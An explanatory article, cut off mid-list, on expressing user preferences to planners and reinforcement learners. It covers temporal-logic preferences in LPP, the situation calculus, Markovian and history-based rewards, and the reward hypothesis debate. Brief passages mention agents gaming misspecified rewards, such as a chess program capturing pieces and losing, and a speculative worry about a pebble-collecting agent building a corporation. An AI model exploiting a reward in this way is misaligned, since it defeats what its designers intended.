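# Specifying what users want: preferences over whole histories in first-order logic, and numeric rewards on states

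## Histories, rewards and the situation calculus

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting point to a goal. In reinforcement learning, another branch, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. Both kinds of program need a specification of what the user wants, which is usually a numeric reward. Each step earns a number that depends on the state of the world and the agent's action at that step, and the program looks for the behaviour with the highest total. Many ordinary wishes are hard to express this way because they concern the order of events, their repetition, or something never happening.

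Some researchers hold that a number for each state is enough to specify what users want, provided the state contains the right information. Others assign numbers to whole histories, which they describe in temporal logic, using operators such as "always" and "eventually". The computer scientists Meghyn Bienvenu, Christian Fritz and Sheila McIlraith prefer to have users rank kinds of plan in LPP, a language based on the situation calculus, which is a logic of action and change.

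### Claire's dinner

In *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011) illustrate their language with a small planning problem. Claire is tired and hungry, and her goal is to be at home and no longer hungry. She can cook, order take-out or go to a restaurant. To cook, she needs a clean kitchen, a recipe she knows and the ingredients, which may mean a trip to the store. She starts the evening at home with a clean kitchen and the ingredients for crêpes but not for spaghetti. Here are four plans that work.

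| Plan | Actions | Stays at home? | Kitchen clean at the end? | Cooks and later washes up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crêpes | cook crêpes, eat them, clean the dishes | yes | yes | yes |
| Spaghetti at home | drive to the store, buy ingredients, drive back, cook, eat | no | no | no |
| Restaurant | drive to the Italian restaurant, order spaghetti, eat, drive home | no | yes | no |
| Take-out | order pizza, eat it | yes | yes | no |

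A planner given only the goal treats all four as equally good, but Claire may care which one she gets. Suppose she wants the kitchen clean at the end of the evening. We can check this by looking at the last state, and express it with a number attached to that state.

Now suppose Claire is trying to form a habit, and wants an evening on which she cooks and later washes the dishes. The final state no longer determines whether she got what she wanted. If she follows the crêpes plan, then drives to the store, buys crêpe ingredients again and drives home, she ends up at home and fed, with a clean kitchen and the ingredients for crêpes. The take-out plan leaves her in exactly the same state, though she neither cooks nor washes anything.

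A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A preference is *non-Markovian* if its satisfaction depends on earlier events that the current state does not record. Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith call the preferences in their language non-Markovian in *Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences*, the 2006 paper that introduced it. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an older paper by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand, perhaps within the last few steps. The coffee on the desk looks the same whether or not anybody asked for it, so the reward has to depend on the *history*, or trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from the start up to some later point.

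### Markov decision processes

The standard model behind numeric rewards is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by five components: a set of states; a set of actions; a transition function P, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action; a reward function R, which assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the reward depends on the state and the action, while Bacchus and colleagues attach it to the state alone. In all three versions, the reward does not depend on anything that happened before the current step.

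A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions; in an MDP it assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The *return* of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.5, a reward of 10 two steps away counts for 2.5 now. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward, and an optimal policy maximizes this value in every state.

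Bellman's equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the best achievable value of a state to the best achievable values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value of an action is the reward now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes. The best action is the one with the highest value.

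A two-state version of Claire's kitchen shows the equation at work. Each step is one evening, the kitchen is either clean or dirty, and γ is 0.5. In a clean kitchen Claire can cook, which earns 14 and leaves the kitchen dirty. In a dirty one she can spend the evening washing up, which earns −4 and makes it clean. In either state she can order take-out, which earns 1 and changes nothing. All outcomes are certain, so there is nothing to average:

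V(clean) = max(14 + 0.5·V(dirty), 1 + 0.5·V(clean))

V(dirty) = max(−4 + 0.5·V(clean), 1 + 0.5·V(dirty))

The solution is V(clean) = 16 and V(dirty) = 4. When the kitchen is clean, cooking gives 14 + 2 = 16 and take-out gives 1 + 8 = 9. When it is dirty, washing up gives −4 + 8 = 4 and take-out gives 1 + 2 = 3. So the optimal policy is to cook when the kitchen is clean and wash up when it is dirty, even though washing up has the lowest immediate reward.

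A program can find these values without algebra by starting with 0 for both states and applying the right-hand sides repeatedly. The first pass gives 14 and 1, with take-out better than washing up in the dirty kitchen. The second pass gives 14.5 and 3, and washing up is now better. The third gives 15.5 and 3.25, and later passes approach 16 and 4. This procedure is called value iteration. It is a form of dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by storing one number for each state and reusing it.

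The number stored for a state has to be correct however the agent got there, which may be impossible when rewards depend on the past. Suppose Claire's first take-out meal is a treat that earns 9, and every later one earns 1 as before. If the kitchen is dirty and she has already had her treat, the state is still worth 4 and she should wash up. If she has not had it, ordering now earns 9 plus half of 4, which makes 11, while washing up first is worth only 5.75, even if she acts optimally from then on. The value of the dirty kitchen and the right action both depend on an event that the words "clean" and "dirty" do not record. No single V(dirty) can therefore satisfy Bellman's equation, and no policy based only on the state of the kitchen is optimal.

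Bacchus and colleagues draw the general conclusion that when rewards depend on history, the standard methods built on Bellman's principle no longer apply, and one would have to search among policies that map whole histories to actions. This search takes a great deal of computation because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. One remedy, called state augmentation, is to add the missing information about the past to the state (here, whether Claire has had her treat).

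### Temporal operators over a finite history

To state a wish about a history precisely, we need a language whose sentences are true or false of histories. Bienvenu and colleagues take most of their language from linear temporal logic, a standard tool for describing how systems behave over time. Each formula is true or false of the part of a history from some point to its end. In the table, f stands for a basic fact about the world, a for an action, and φ and ψ for any formulas.

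| Expression | True when | Dinner formula |
|---|---|---|
| `final(f)` | f holds in the last state | `final(kitchenClean)`: the kitchen is clean at the end |
| `occ(a)` | the first action of the stretch is a | `occ(cook(crêpes))`: Claire begins by cooking crêpes |
| `next(φ)` | at least one more action follows, and φ is true of what comes after it | `next(occ(eat(crêpes)))`: the second thing she does is eat crêpes |
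| `always(φ)` | φ is true at every point | `always(at(home))`: she never leaves home |
| `eventually(φ)` | φ is true at some point | `eventually(occ(orderTakeout(pizza, pizzaPlace)))`: at some point she orders a pizza |
| `until(φ, ψ)` | ψ is true at some point, and φ at every point before it | `until(at(home), sated)`: she stays at home until she is full |

A fact with no operator around it concerns only the start of the stretch. So `hasIngredients(spaghetti)`, used alone to describe the evening, is true if Claire has the ingredients at the start, and buying them later makes no difference.

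The operators combine with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "for some" (∃) and "for all" (∀), and they nest. Claire's wish to cook and later wash up becomes

`∃x eventually(occ(cook(x)) ∧ eventually(occ(cleanDishes)))`

At the start of the crêpes plan, the next action is cooking and washing the dishes lies two actions ahead, so the inner `eventually` is also true and the plan satisfies the formula. The plan for spaghetti at home fails because Claire cooks but doesn't wash the dishes afterwards. Another formula forbids driving in the snow: `always(¬(∃x∃y occ(drive(x, y)) ∧ isSnowing))`. It links an action to the conditions under which Claire performs it, at every moment of the plan.

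Standard linear temporal logic describes infinite sequences, but a plan is finite. At the end of a plan, `next(φ)` is false for every φ because no action follows. "Not next φ" is therefore weaker than "next not φ", since at that point the first is true and the second is false. `eventually` is also stricter than in everyday speech, because φ must hold by the end of the plan. If the plan ends tonight, dishes that Claire means to wash tomorrow do not count.

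### The situation calculus

To evaluate such formulas, a program must know what each action does, and the situation calculus provides a way to describe this. John McCarthy devised the calculus, and LPP uses the version that Ray Reiter and his group developed at the University of Toronto. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) describes it as a first-order language for changing worlds in which every change results from a named action. "First-order" means that the language can express general claims about objects and their relations, using phrases like "every meal" or "some restaurant", instead of listing each case.

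The constant S₀ is the initial situation, before anything has happened. The term do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. Cooking crêpes and then eating them leads to do(eat(crêpes), do(cook(crêpes), S₀)), where the innermost action happens first. A *fluent* is a property or relation whose truth can change from one situation to the next, so it takes the situation as an extra argument, as in at(home, s) and kitchenClean(s). The temporal formulas above omit this argument for brevity. Relations that never change, such as which dishes are Chinese food, don't need it.

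Two kinds of axiom describe the actions. A *precondition axiom* gives the circumstances in which an action is possible, written Poss. For washing up, Bienvenu and colleagues have

Poss(cleanDishes, s) ≡ at(home, s)

where ≡ means "if and only if": Claire can clean the dishes exactly when she is at home. The axiom for cooking has the same form and a longer list of conditions. Claire must be at home in a clean kitchen, the thing she cooks must be a meal, and she needs both the recipe and the ingredients for it.

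The other kind covers effects and has to deal with an old difficulty, the *frame problem*. Cooking dirties the kitchen, but it does not move Claire to the store or change what she knows. Even facts this obvious follow in logic only from an axiom. The obvious approach is to write an axiom for everything that each action leaves unchanged, which Soutchanski notes can take about 2 × A × F axioms for A actions and F fluents. Leaving out walking and the weather, the dinner domain has seven actions and five fluents, so it could need about 70 of these axioms.

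Reiter's solution is a single *successor state axiom* for each fluent. The fluent holds after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it held before and the action does not make it false. The solution assumes that the modeller has listed every way in which the fluent can change. Together with one precondition axiom for each action, that makes twelve axioms for the dinner domain in place of up to 70, plus some routine ones ensuring that different action names refer to different actions. For the kitchen the successor state axiom reads

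kitchenClean(do(a, s)) ≡ a = cleanDishes ∨ (kitchenClean(s) ∧ ∀y a ≠ cook(y))

Follow it through the crêpes plan, starting from a clean kitchen in S₀.

1. Claire cooks crêpes. The action is not cleanDishes, so the first half of the right-hand side is false. The kitchen was clean before, but the action is an instance of cook(y), so the second half is false too. The kitchen is now dirty.
2. She eats. Eating is neither cleaning nor cooking, so the kitchen stays as it was. It was dirty, so it is still dirty. No separate axiom about eating and kitchens is necessary.
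3. She cleans the dishes. The first half is true, and the kitchen is clean again, whatever its condition before.

The axiom also shows that a small change to a wish can affect whether it is Markovian. Suppose Claire wants every bout of cooking to be followed at some point by dishwashing. Although this wish refers to past events, in this domain it is equivalent to `final(kitchenClean)`, because the kitchen starts clean, only cooking dirties it, and only washing up makes it clean again. The fluent does not capture the wish to cook *and* wash up, since the kitchen is also clean after an evening of take-out.

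Planning now becomes a question of logic. A situation is *executable* if every action in it was possible at the moment Claire performed it. do(eat(pizza), S₀) is a perfectly good term, but it is not executable, because at the start there is no pizza to eat. Given the axioms D and a goal G, the task is to find a situation for which one can prove

D ⊨ ∃s (executable(s) ∧ G(s))

where ⊨ means "logically implies". For Claire, G(s) is at(home, s) ∧ sated(s), and do(eat(crêpes), do(cook(crêpes), S₀)) is one answer. The plan is simply the list of actions inside the term. Nobody has to plan by general theorem proving, which is slow; Bienvenu and colleagues use the logic to define what a correct answer is and leave the search to a specialised planner.

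### Situations are histories

In Reiter's version of the situation calculus, a situation is a finite sequence of actions. As he put it in a position statement for Sandewall's *NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change*, "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history." Different sequences are different situations, so situations form a tree that branches at every choice of action, and its branches never rejoin.

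Different histories can lead to the same state. Suppose Claire orders a pizza and eats it, and on another evening does the same after driving to the store and straight back. The two situations agree on every fluent, including her location, the kitchen, the ingredients and her full stomach. They are still distinct situations, and `always(at(home))` is true only of the first. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Planning with Individuals and Relations*, makes the same point with a robot that leaves a room and returns, and adds that the states would differ if the model included the robot's battery. A situation retains all the actions, but how much of the past a state retains depends on which fluents the modeller chose to include.

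In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had treated situations as snapshots of the world. In the review discussion of *Foundations for the Situation Calculus* in *Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*, Hayes complained that Reiter had changed the meaning of a term that had been in use for about 25 years. Reiter replied that he had explicitly presented his paper as the situations-as-histories variant. The mathematician Graham White wondered whether the two readings were just different notations for the same thing. Hayes thought not, and compared the difference to the one between a position and a velocity. For preferences, Hayes is right, because on the snapshot reading Claire's two pizza evenings end in the same situation, so we could not use a wish to stay at home to distinguish them.

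A list of actions can represent a full history of states and actions only because actions in this basic version have fixed effects and, in the dinner problem, the initial situation is completely known. S₀ and the actions then determine every state along the way. In an MDP with chance outcomes, the same actions can lead from the same initial state through different later states.

### Order, levels and numbers

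Preferences also differ in how much information they give about the strength of a preference. An *ordinal* preference only ranks options, as when Claire likes spaghetti better than pizza, and pizza better than crêpes. A *qualitative* preference also places them at levels on a shared scale, such as best, good, indifferent, bad and worst. A *quantitative* preference gives them numbers that are meant to be added or averaged, as MDP rewards are.

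The shared scale matters when a person has two wishes at once. Suppose Claire also wants little trouble, and so ranks take-out first, cooking without leaving home second and a restaurant third. The restaurant plan has her favourite food but ranks third for trouble, while the take-out plan has her second choice of food and ranks first for trouble. The two orders alone don't determine which plan she prefers. Suppose she instead grades the options on one scale, with spaghetti and take-out as best, pizza as good and a restaurant as bad. If she judges an evening by its worst feature, she prefers the take-out plan, because nothing about it is worse than good. Bienvenu and colleagues go beyond orders for this reason. They argue that orders can be combined only in limited and sometimes unnatural ways, which leave many pairs of plans unranked.

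Numbers also allow trade-offs, in which a large gain on one count makes up for several small losses on others. But whoever supplies them has to get more right, because the sizes of the gaps now affect the result. If the reward for take-out in the two-state kitchen rises from 1 to 3 and the other rewards stay the same, their order doesn't change, with cooking first, take-out second and washing up last. But a dirty kitchen is now worth 6 if Claire orders take-out every evening and only 4.5 if she washes up, so the optimal policy is never to wash the dishes.

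## The view that a number for each state is enough

Many researchers in reinforcement learning prefer rewards to any other way of stating a goal, even though rewards are easy to get slightly wrong. Some hold that rewards can express every goal.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, called this idea the *reward hypothesis*: everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, supports it with examples. A robot learning to walk gets a reward at each step proportional to its forward motion. A robot learning to escape from a maze gets −1 for every step it spends inside, so it does best to leave quickly. A chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto warn against also rewarding it for capturing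 pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They want the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, and the agent to work out how. Wishes like Claire's blur this distinction, because part of what she wants, staying at home all evening, concerns how she gets her dinner.

Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes more boldly that perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities associated with intelligence can all arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. Its example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To earn that reward, the robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where they are, and encourage young children to make less mess. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward for winning and discovered new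 opening sequences without being rewarded for good openings. The paper gives no guarantee about how much experience such learning would take. Sutton said in an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) that reward is "enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

The two claims are independent. A cleanliness reward might produce a very capable robot even if some of Claire's wishes corresponded to no reward. Only the reward hypothesis matters for specifying what users want.

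### One number for everything

Markovian rewards make planning much easier. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) have doubts about the reward hypothesis, but they point out that every MDP has at least one optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and that dynamic programming can find it. In the two-state kitchen, Claire has two options every evening. Over the first ten evenings, a policy based on her whole history has to specify a choice after each of 1,023 possible histories, while a policy based on the kitchen's state has to specify only two choices, one for each state.

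Numbers also put different outcomes on one scale, so the same arithmetic handles trade-offs and risk. Suppose a restaurant meal is worth 10 to Claire, the drives there and back are worth −2 each, and an evening at home with a pizza is worth 5. Going out is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so she goes. If there is a one-in-four chance that the restaurant is closed, going out is worth only 0.75 · 10 − 4 = 3.5, so she stays at home. Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of aims, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk, and that it can come from a person who can't define what she wants but recognises it when she sees it. They prefer this general formulation to special ones for several objectives or for risk, arguing that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

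In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse that last argument. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, but not the other way round. They add that weighted sums can miss some good compromises between aims. An agent that learns separately about taste, cost and cleanliness can also adapt almost at once when Claire's priorities change, whereas an agent that has learned only from the total must start learning again.

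Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. Silver and colleagues had suggested that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, quarry stone and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity in order to make paperclips. They concede that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation, and that an agent with one reward might develop several internal objectives, much as evolution produced hunger and thirst. Much of their case is therefore that designers will find it easier to write down several rewards than one that captures everything. But using several rewards does not make it possible to reward an agent for its history. If the rewards depend only on the current step, they are as Markovian as a single reward, and the agent still gets no credit for cooking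 first and washing up later.

### From choices between gambles to utilities

The argument so far works only if Claire can supply the numbers. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from a person's choices. Let A, B and C be gambles, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and let pA + (1 − p)C be the gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A ≿ B means that Claire likes A at least as much as B, and A ∼ B means that she is indifferent between them. Their theorem requires her preferences to satisfy four axioms.

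- *Completeness*: for any A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A. Claire may be indifferent between two gambles, but she may not find them impossible to compare.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- *Independence*: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. If she prefers pizza to crêpes, she also prefers a coin flip between pizza and soup to one between crêpes and soup.
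- *Continuity*: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some p for which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B.

A person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u, called a utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to construct u. Suppose Claire likes spaghetti best, then pizza, then crêpes. We can set u(spaghetti) = 1 and u(crêpes) = 0. To find u(pizza), we offer her a choice between a certain pizza and a gamble on spaghetti or crêpes, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of spaghetti is 0.6, then u(pizza) = 0.6. An even chance of spaghetti or crêpes has an expected u of 0.5, so she should choose a certain pizza over that gamble.

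The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 20, the pizza is worth 26 and the gamble 25, so Claire still takes the pizza. Squaring the utilities also keeps the meals in order, but it gives the pizza 0.36 and the gamble 0.5, which reverses her choice. Utilities are therefore unique up to scale and origin, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the gaps between them reflect how Claire chooses when risk is involved.

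Critics have objected to several of the axioms. Completeness requires that a walk on the beach and breakfast be comparable, and Abel and colleagues ask what common scale one could use to compare them. The objection applies to LPP as well as to rewards, because LPP's shared scale also makes plans comparable.

Limits on risk conflict with independence. Suppose Claire wants the tastiest dinner she can get with at most a 50% chance of a dirty kitchen. She prefers pizza to spaghetti cooked at home, which is certain to leave a mess. But she prefers a coin flip between that spaghetti and crêpes (after which she always washes up) to a coin flip between pizza and crêpes, because the spaghetti is tastier than the pizza and the first flip is just within her limit. Once the coin has landed on spaghetti, a dirty kitchen is certain and her rule favours pizza, so what she should do next depends on a branch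 of the gamble that never happened. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), who discuss goals of this kind in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out this consequence and think it much harder to defend than a violation of independence alone.

### A fifth axiom for Markovian rewards

The theorem applies to any outcomes, including whole histories. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over gambles whose outcomes are finite histories, and the four axioms give each history h a utility u(h). The reward after each step can then be the change in the utility of the agent's history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. In this sense rewards can represent any preference that satisfies the four axioms, including Claire's wish to cook and later wash up. But each reward may depend on everything that came before, and computing it may require a complete memory, so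 the four axioms alone do not guarantee a Markovian reward.

Bowling and colleagues identify this as a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a transition, which is what the agent observes and does in one step, and let t·A be the gamble A with t placed at the front of every history in it. The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from one transition to another. The axiom states that for all gambles A and B and all transitions t,

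(1/(γ(t)+1))·(t·A) + (γ(t)/(γ(t)+1))·B ∼ (1/(γ(t)+1))·(t·B) + (γ(t)/(γ(t)+1))·A

When γ(t) = 1, both sides are coin flips. One side gives A delayed by t or B without delay, the other gives B delayed by t or A without delay, and the axiom requires indifference between them. In terms of utilities, the general formula becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Adding the same first step to two futures can shrink or erase the difference in their utilities, but it cannot reverse their order. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is the utility of the single step t, the equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), the familiar sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows.

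A case with two steps shows what the axiom rules out. Claire orders take-out on two evenings, either pizza or noodles each time, and she wants two different meals. The kitchen is clean and she is hungry at the start of both evenings, so the state is the same. She prefers pizza then noodles to pizza twice, and noodles then pizza to noodles twice. The axiom then requires

0 < u(pizza, noodles) − u(pizza, pizza) = γ(pizza) · [u(noodles) − u(pizza)]

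0 < u(noodles, pizza) − u(noodles, noodles) = γ(noodles) · [u(pizza) − u(noodles)]

The first line requires noodles alone to be worth more than pizza alone, and the second requires the opposite. No utilities satisfy both, so no Markovian reward on this state expresses the wish. The wish still satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because it can be expressed as the expected value of a utility that gives 1 to any pair of different meals and 0 to everything else. A 2021 paper by Abel and others on the limits of Markovian rewards gives counterexamples, and Bowling and colleagues trace one of them to the same violation.

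Bowling and colleagues' main theorem is that preferences over gambles on histories satisfy the five axioms if and only if some Markovian reward r, together with a discount γ(t), ranks all those gambles in the same order by expected return. The reward is unique up to scale. They have also published the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

They also give a procedure for finding the reward that only requires comparing histories of one or two steps and gambles on them. If one evening of take-out has utility 1 and two in a row have utility 1.5, then the reward r is 1, and since 1 + γ · 1 = 1.5, the discount γ is 0.5.

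The theorem concerns histories, but a planner has to choose between policies. In a given environment, each policy produces a probability distribution over histories of n steps, for every n. Bowling and colleagues use two assumptions to connect histories to policies. The first is that a user likes policy π₁ at least as much as π₂ if and only if, for every n from some N onward, she likes π₁'s distribution at least as much as π₂'s, whatever she prefers at shorter lengths. The second is that rewards rank policies in the corresponding way, by comparing expected returns over the first n steps for every n from some point onward.

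One consequence is that two policies must be equally good if they always produce the same histories. If the kitchen never gets dirty, Claire can't prefer a robot that would have cleaned it to one that wouldn't have.

This theorem settles the reward hypothesis only conditionally, although *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the hypothesis as settled by it. A goal that has no Markovian reward must violate at least one of the theorem's axioms or assumptions. In the example of Claire's two take-out meals, the goal violates temporal γ-indifference.

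### Reward as a language for goals

If preferences come first and the numbers are derived from them, a reward function is a way of writing down a preference. Abel and Ho (2026) develop this idea in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, using a distinction from linguistics. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax, or form, but share their semantics, the situation they describe. On this account, rewards are syntax, and their meaning is a preference relation over policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward in Claire's two-state kitchen changes the numbers but preserves the ranking of policies, so the meaning stays the same.

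Other changes to a reward preserve the best behaviour only under strict conditions. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself whenever she improves on the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises herself for getting slower, she earns the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and improving again.

This account distinguishes between the preferences a goal language can express and how easily an agent can use the language. Two goals may mean nearly the same thing but differ greatly in how easy they are to use. "Cook at home more" is a better starting point for a plan than "eat out less", because it is easier to think of one dish than of all the restaurants to avoid. Markovian rewards are convenient because they allow dynamic programming. Abel and Ho suggest that researchers arguably chose the usual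 rules for adding up rewards to keep this computation simple; average reward per step, for example, is harder to compute than a discounted sum.

They do not conclude that Markovian rewards are enough, and they list temporal logic among the more expressive alternatives. But their account supports a more modest defence of rewards than Sutton's. On this defence, someone who needs to express only a limited range of wishes can reasonably accept a less expressive language in exchange for faster planning.

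### Putting the past into the state

When a user's wish depends on history, defenders of the reward hypothesis reply that the modeller has left something out of the state. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a requirement on how the modeller describes the state, not as a limit on which decision problems the model can handle. They require the state to include anything in the past that affects the future, and they explicitly allow it to contain memories.

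For the two take-out evenings, the contradiction disappears if the state also records what Claire ate the night before and the reward is 1 whenever tonight's meal is different. Noodles after pizza and noodles after noodles are then different transitions with different rewards.

Bowling and colleagues apply the same remedy to an example about risk. An agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. Its score is the average total minus a penalty for variance, say three times the variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so it scores 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, the total is always 1 and it scores 1. The better policy depends on the first reward, so the state has to record it.

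Adding memory to the state reproduces the best behaviour here, but the variance penalty is still not an expected utility. Under this penalty, a certain total of 1 ranks above an even chance of 1 or 2, but the ranking reverses if each option has a half chance of being replaced by a total of 3. This reversal violates the independence axiom, however much the state contains.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. But prediction can require less information than comparison. In Claire's kitchen, "clean" or "dirty" is enough to predict what cooking or washing up will do, but not to tell whether she has had her treat. The modeller therefore has to add facts to the state only because the user cares about them. Bowling and colleagues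 suggest attaching a finite-state machine, which tracks relevant events by moving between a fixed number of internal states. They expect that a version of their fifth axiom would then cover the rewards the machine defines.

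## The view that rewards should be attached to histories

For Claire's two take-out evenings, the fact to add to the state was easy to identify, but Bacchus and colleagues point out that the choice often takes considerable cleverness, especially if the state has to stay small. They propose that users attach rewards to statements about the history, and that a program work out which facts about the past the state must include. The rewards are still numbers, and the agent still maximises their discounted sum.

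### Coffee on request

A *decision process with non-Markovian rewards*, or NMRDP, has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as an MDP, but its reward depends on the whole history s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Nobody can list a number for every history, because there are infinitely many. The user instead writes a short list of formulas φ₁, φ₂, … and gives each one a number r₁, r₂, … The reward at step n is the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far:

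R(s₀, …, sₙ) = Σ { rᵢ : φᵢ is true of s₀, …, sₙ }

The temporal operators in Claire's dinner problem refer forward from some point in a plan. Bacchus and colleagues use operators that refer back from the current state, because a reward should depend on what has happened and not on what the agent may do later.

| Expression | True now when |
|---|---|
| `previously(φ)` | there was an earlier state, and φ was true in the latest one |
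| `once(φ)` | φ is true now or was true at some earlier point |
| `since(φ, ψ)` | ψ is true now or was true earlier, and φ has been true at every point after that |

In their coffee example, let `requested` be true in a state where somebody asks for coffee, and `delivered` in a state where the robot delivers it. The formula `delivered ∧ once(requested)` rules out rewards before anybody has asked for coffee, but after a single request the robot can go on earning them all day. To reward only the first delivery after a request, the user can write

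`delivered ∧ previously(since(¬delivered, requested))`

This is true if the robot is delivering coffee now and, one step ago, somebody had asked for coffee and none had arrived since.

Users can also reward speed. Bacchus and colleagues give three formulas, which assign r₁ to a delivery one step after a request, r₂ to a delivery at most two steps after, and r₃ to a delivery at most three steps after. The rewards add up, so a delivery one step after the request receives all three. If r₁ = 5, r₂ = 3 and r₃ = 2, a delivery receives 10 after one step, 5 after two and 2 after three.

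| Steps since the latest request | Reward | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₁ + r₂ + r₃ | 10 |
| 2 | r₂ + r₃ | 5 |
| 3 | r₃ | 2 |
| 4 or more | none | 0 |

The total reward depends on exactly what `delivered` means. Suppose it means that there is coffee on the desk, and the coffee stays there. A robot that delivers after one step then earns 10, 5 and 2 at successive steps, a total of 17 for one cup. Bacchus and colleagues note that such formulas allow several rewards for one request, and that adding the "no coffee since" condition from the earlier formula prevents this.

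The same language can express Claire's treat, where her first take-out meal earns 9 and each later one earns 1. If the state records what she did that evening, she can assign a reward of 1 to `takeout` and 8 to `takeout ∧ ¬previously(once(takeout))`. Both formulas are true at her first take-out meal, and only `takeout` is true at each later one.

### Working out what to remember

Dynamic programming still needs a Markovian reward, so Bacchus and colleagues translate the NMRDP into an ordinary MDP with a larger set of states. Their main tool is *regression*. Given a formula and the current state, regression produces the formula that must have been true one step earlier for the original to be true now. It follows a few rules:

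- A basic fact becomes "true" if it holds in the current state and "false" if it doesn't.
- `previously(φ)` becomes φ.
- `since(φ, ψ)`, for basic facts φ and ψ, becomes "true" if ψ holds now. If only φ holds now, the formula stays as it is. If neither holds, it becomes "false".
- For "and" and "not", regression applies to each part separately.

We can carry out the construction by hand for the coffee robot. Suppose each state contains a request, a delivery or neither, but never both. Let `waiting` stand for `since(¬delivered, requested)`. The reward formula is then `delivered ∧ previously(waiting)`, and we set its reward to 10.

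1. Regress the reward formula through a delivery. The first part becomes "true" and the second becomes `waiting`, so the robot earns the reward if `waiting` was true one step earlier. Through a request or a quiet moment, the formula becomes "false", because without a delivery no past can earn the reward.
2. The state therefore has to record whether `waiting` is true. Regress `waiting` in turn. Through a request it becomes "true", through a delivery "false", and through a quiet moment it remains `waiting`.
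3. This step has produced no new formulas, so the list is complete.

The program now labels the states, starting with histories of length one. It works out which formulas on the list are true and follows every possible transition, adding an extended state whenever it finds a new combination of state and label. A request needs only one extended state, because it always leaves somebody waiting. A quiet moment needs two, because somebody may or may not be waiting, and a delivery needs two, because it may or may not have earned the reward.

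| Extended state | Reward | Next, if a request | Next, if a delivery | Next, if quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, nobody waiting | 0 | Request | Unwanted delivery | Quiet, nobody waiting |
| Request | 0 | Request | Wanted delivery | Quiet, somebody waiting |
| Quiet, somebody waiting | 0 | Request | Wanted delivery | Quiet, somebody waiting |
| Wanted delivery | 10 | Request | Unwanted delivery | Quiet, nobody waiting |
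| Unwanted delivery | 0 | Request | Unwanted delivery | Quiet, nobody waiting |

For the history quiet, request, quiet, delivery, delivery, the table gives rewards of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, as the original formula does, but each reward now depends only on the current extended state.

Bacchus and colleagues define when such an expanded MDP is equivalent to the original process. It has to meet three conditions:

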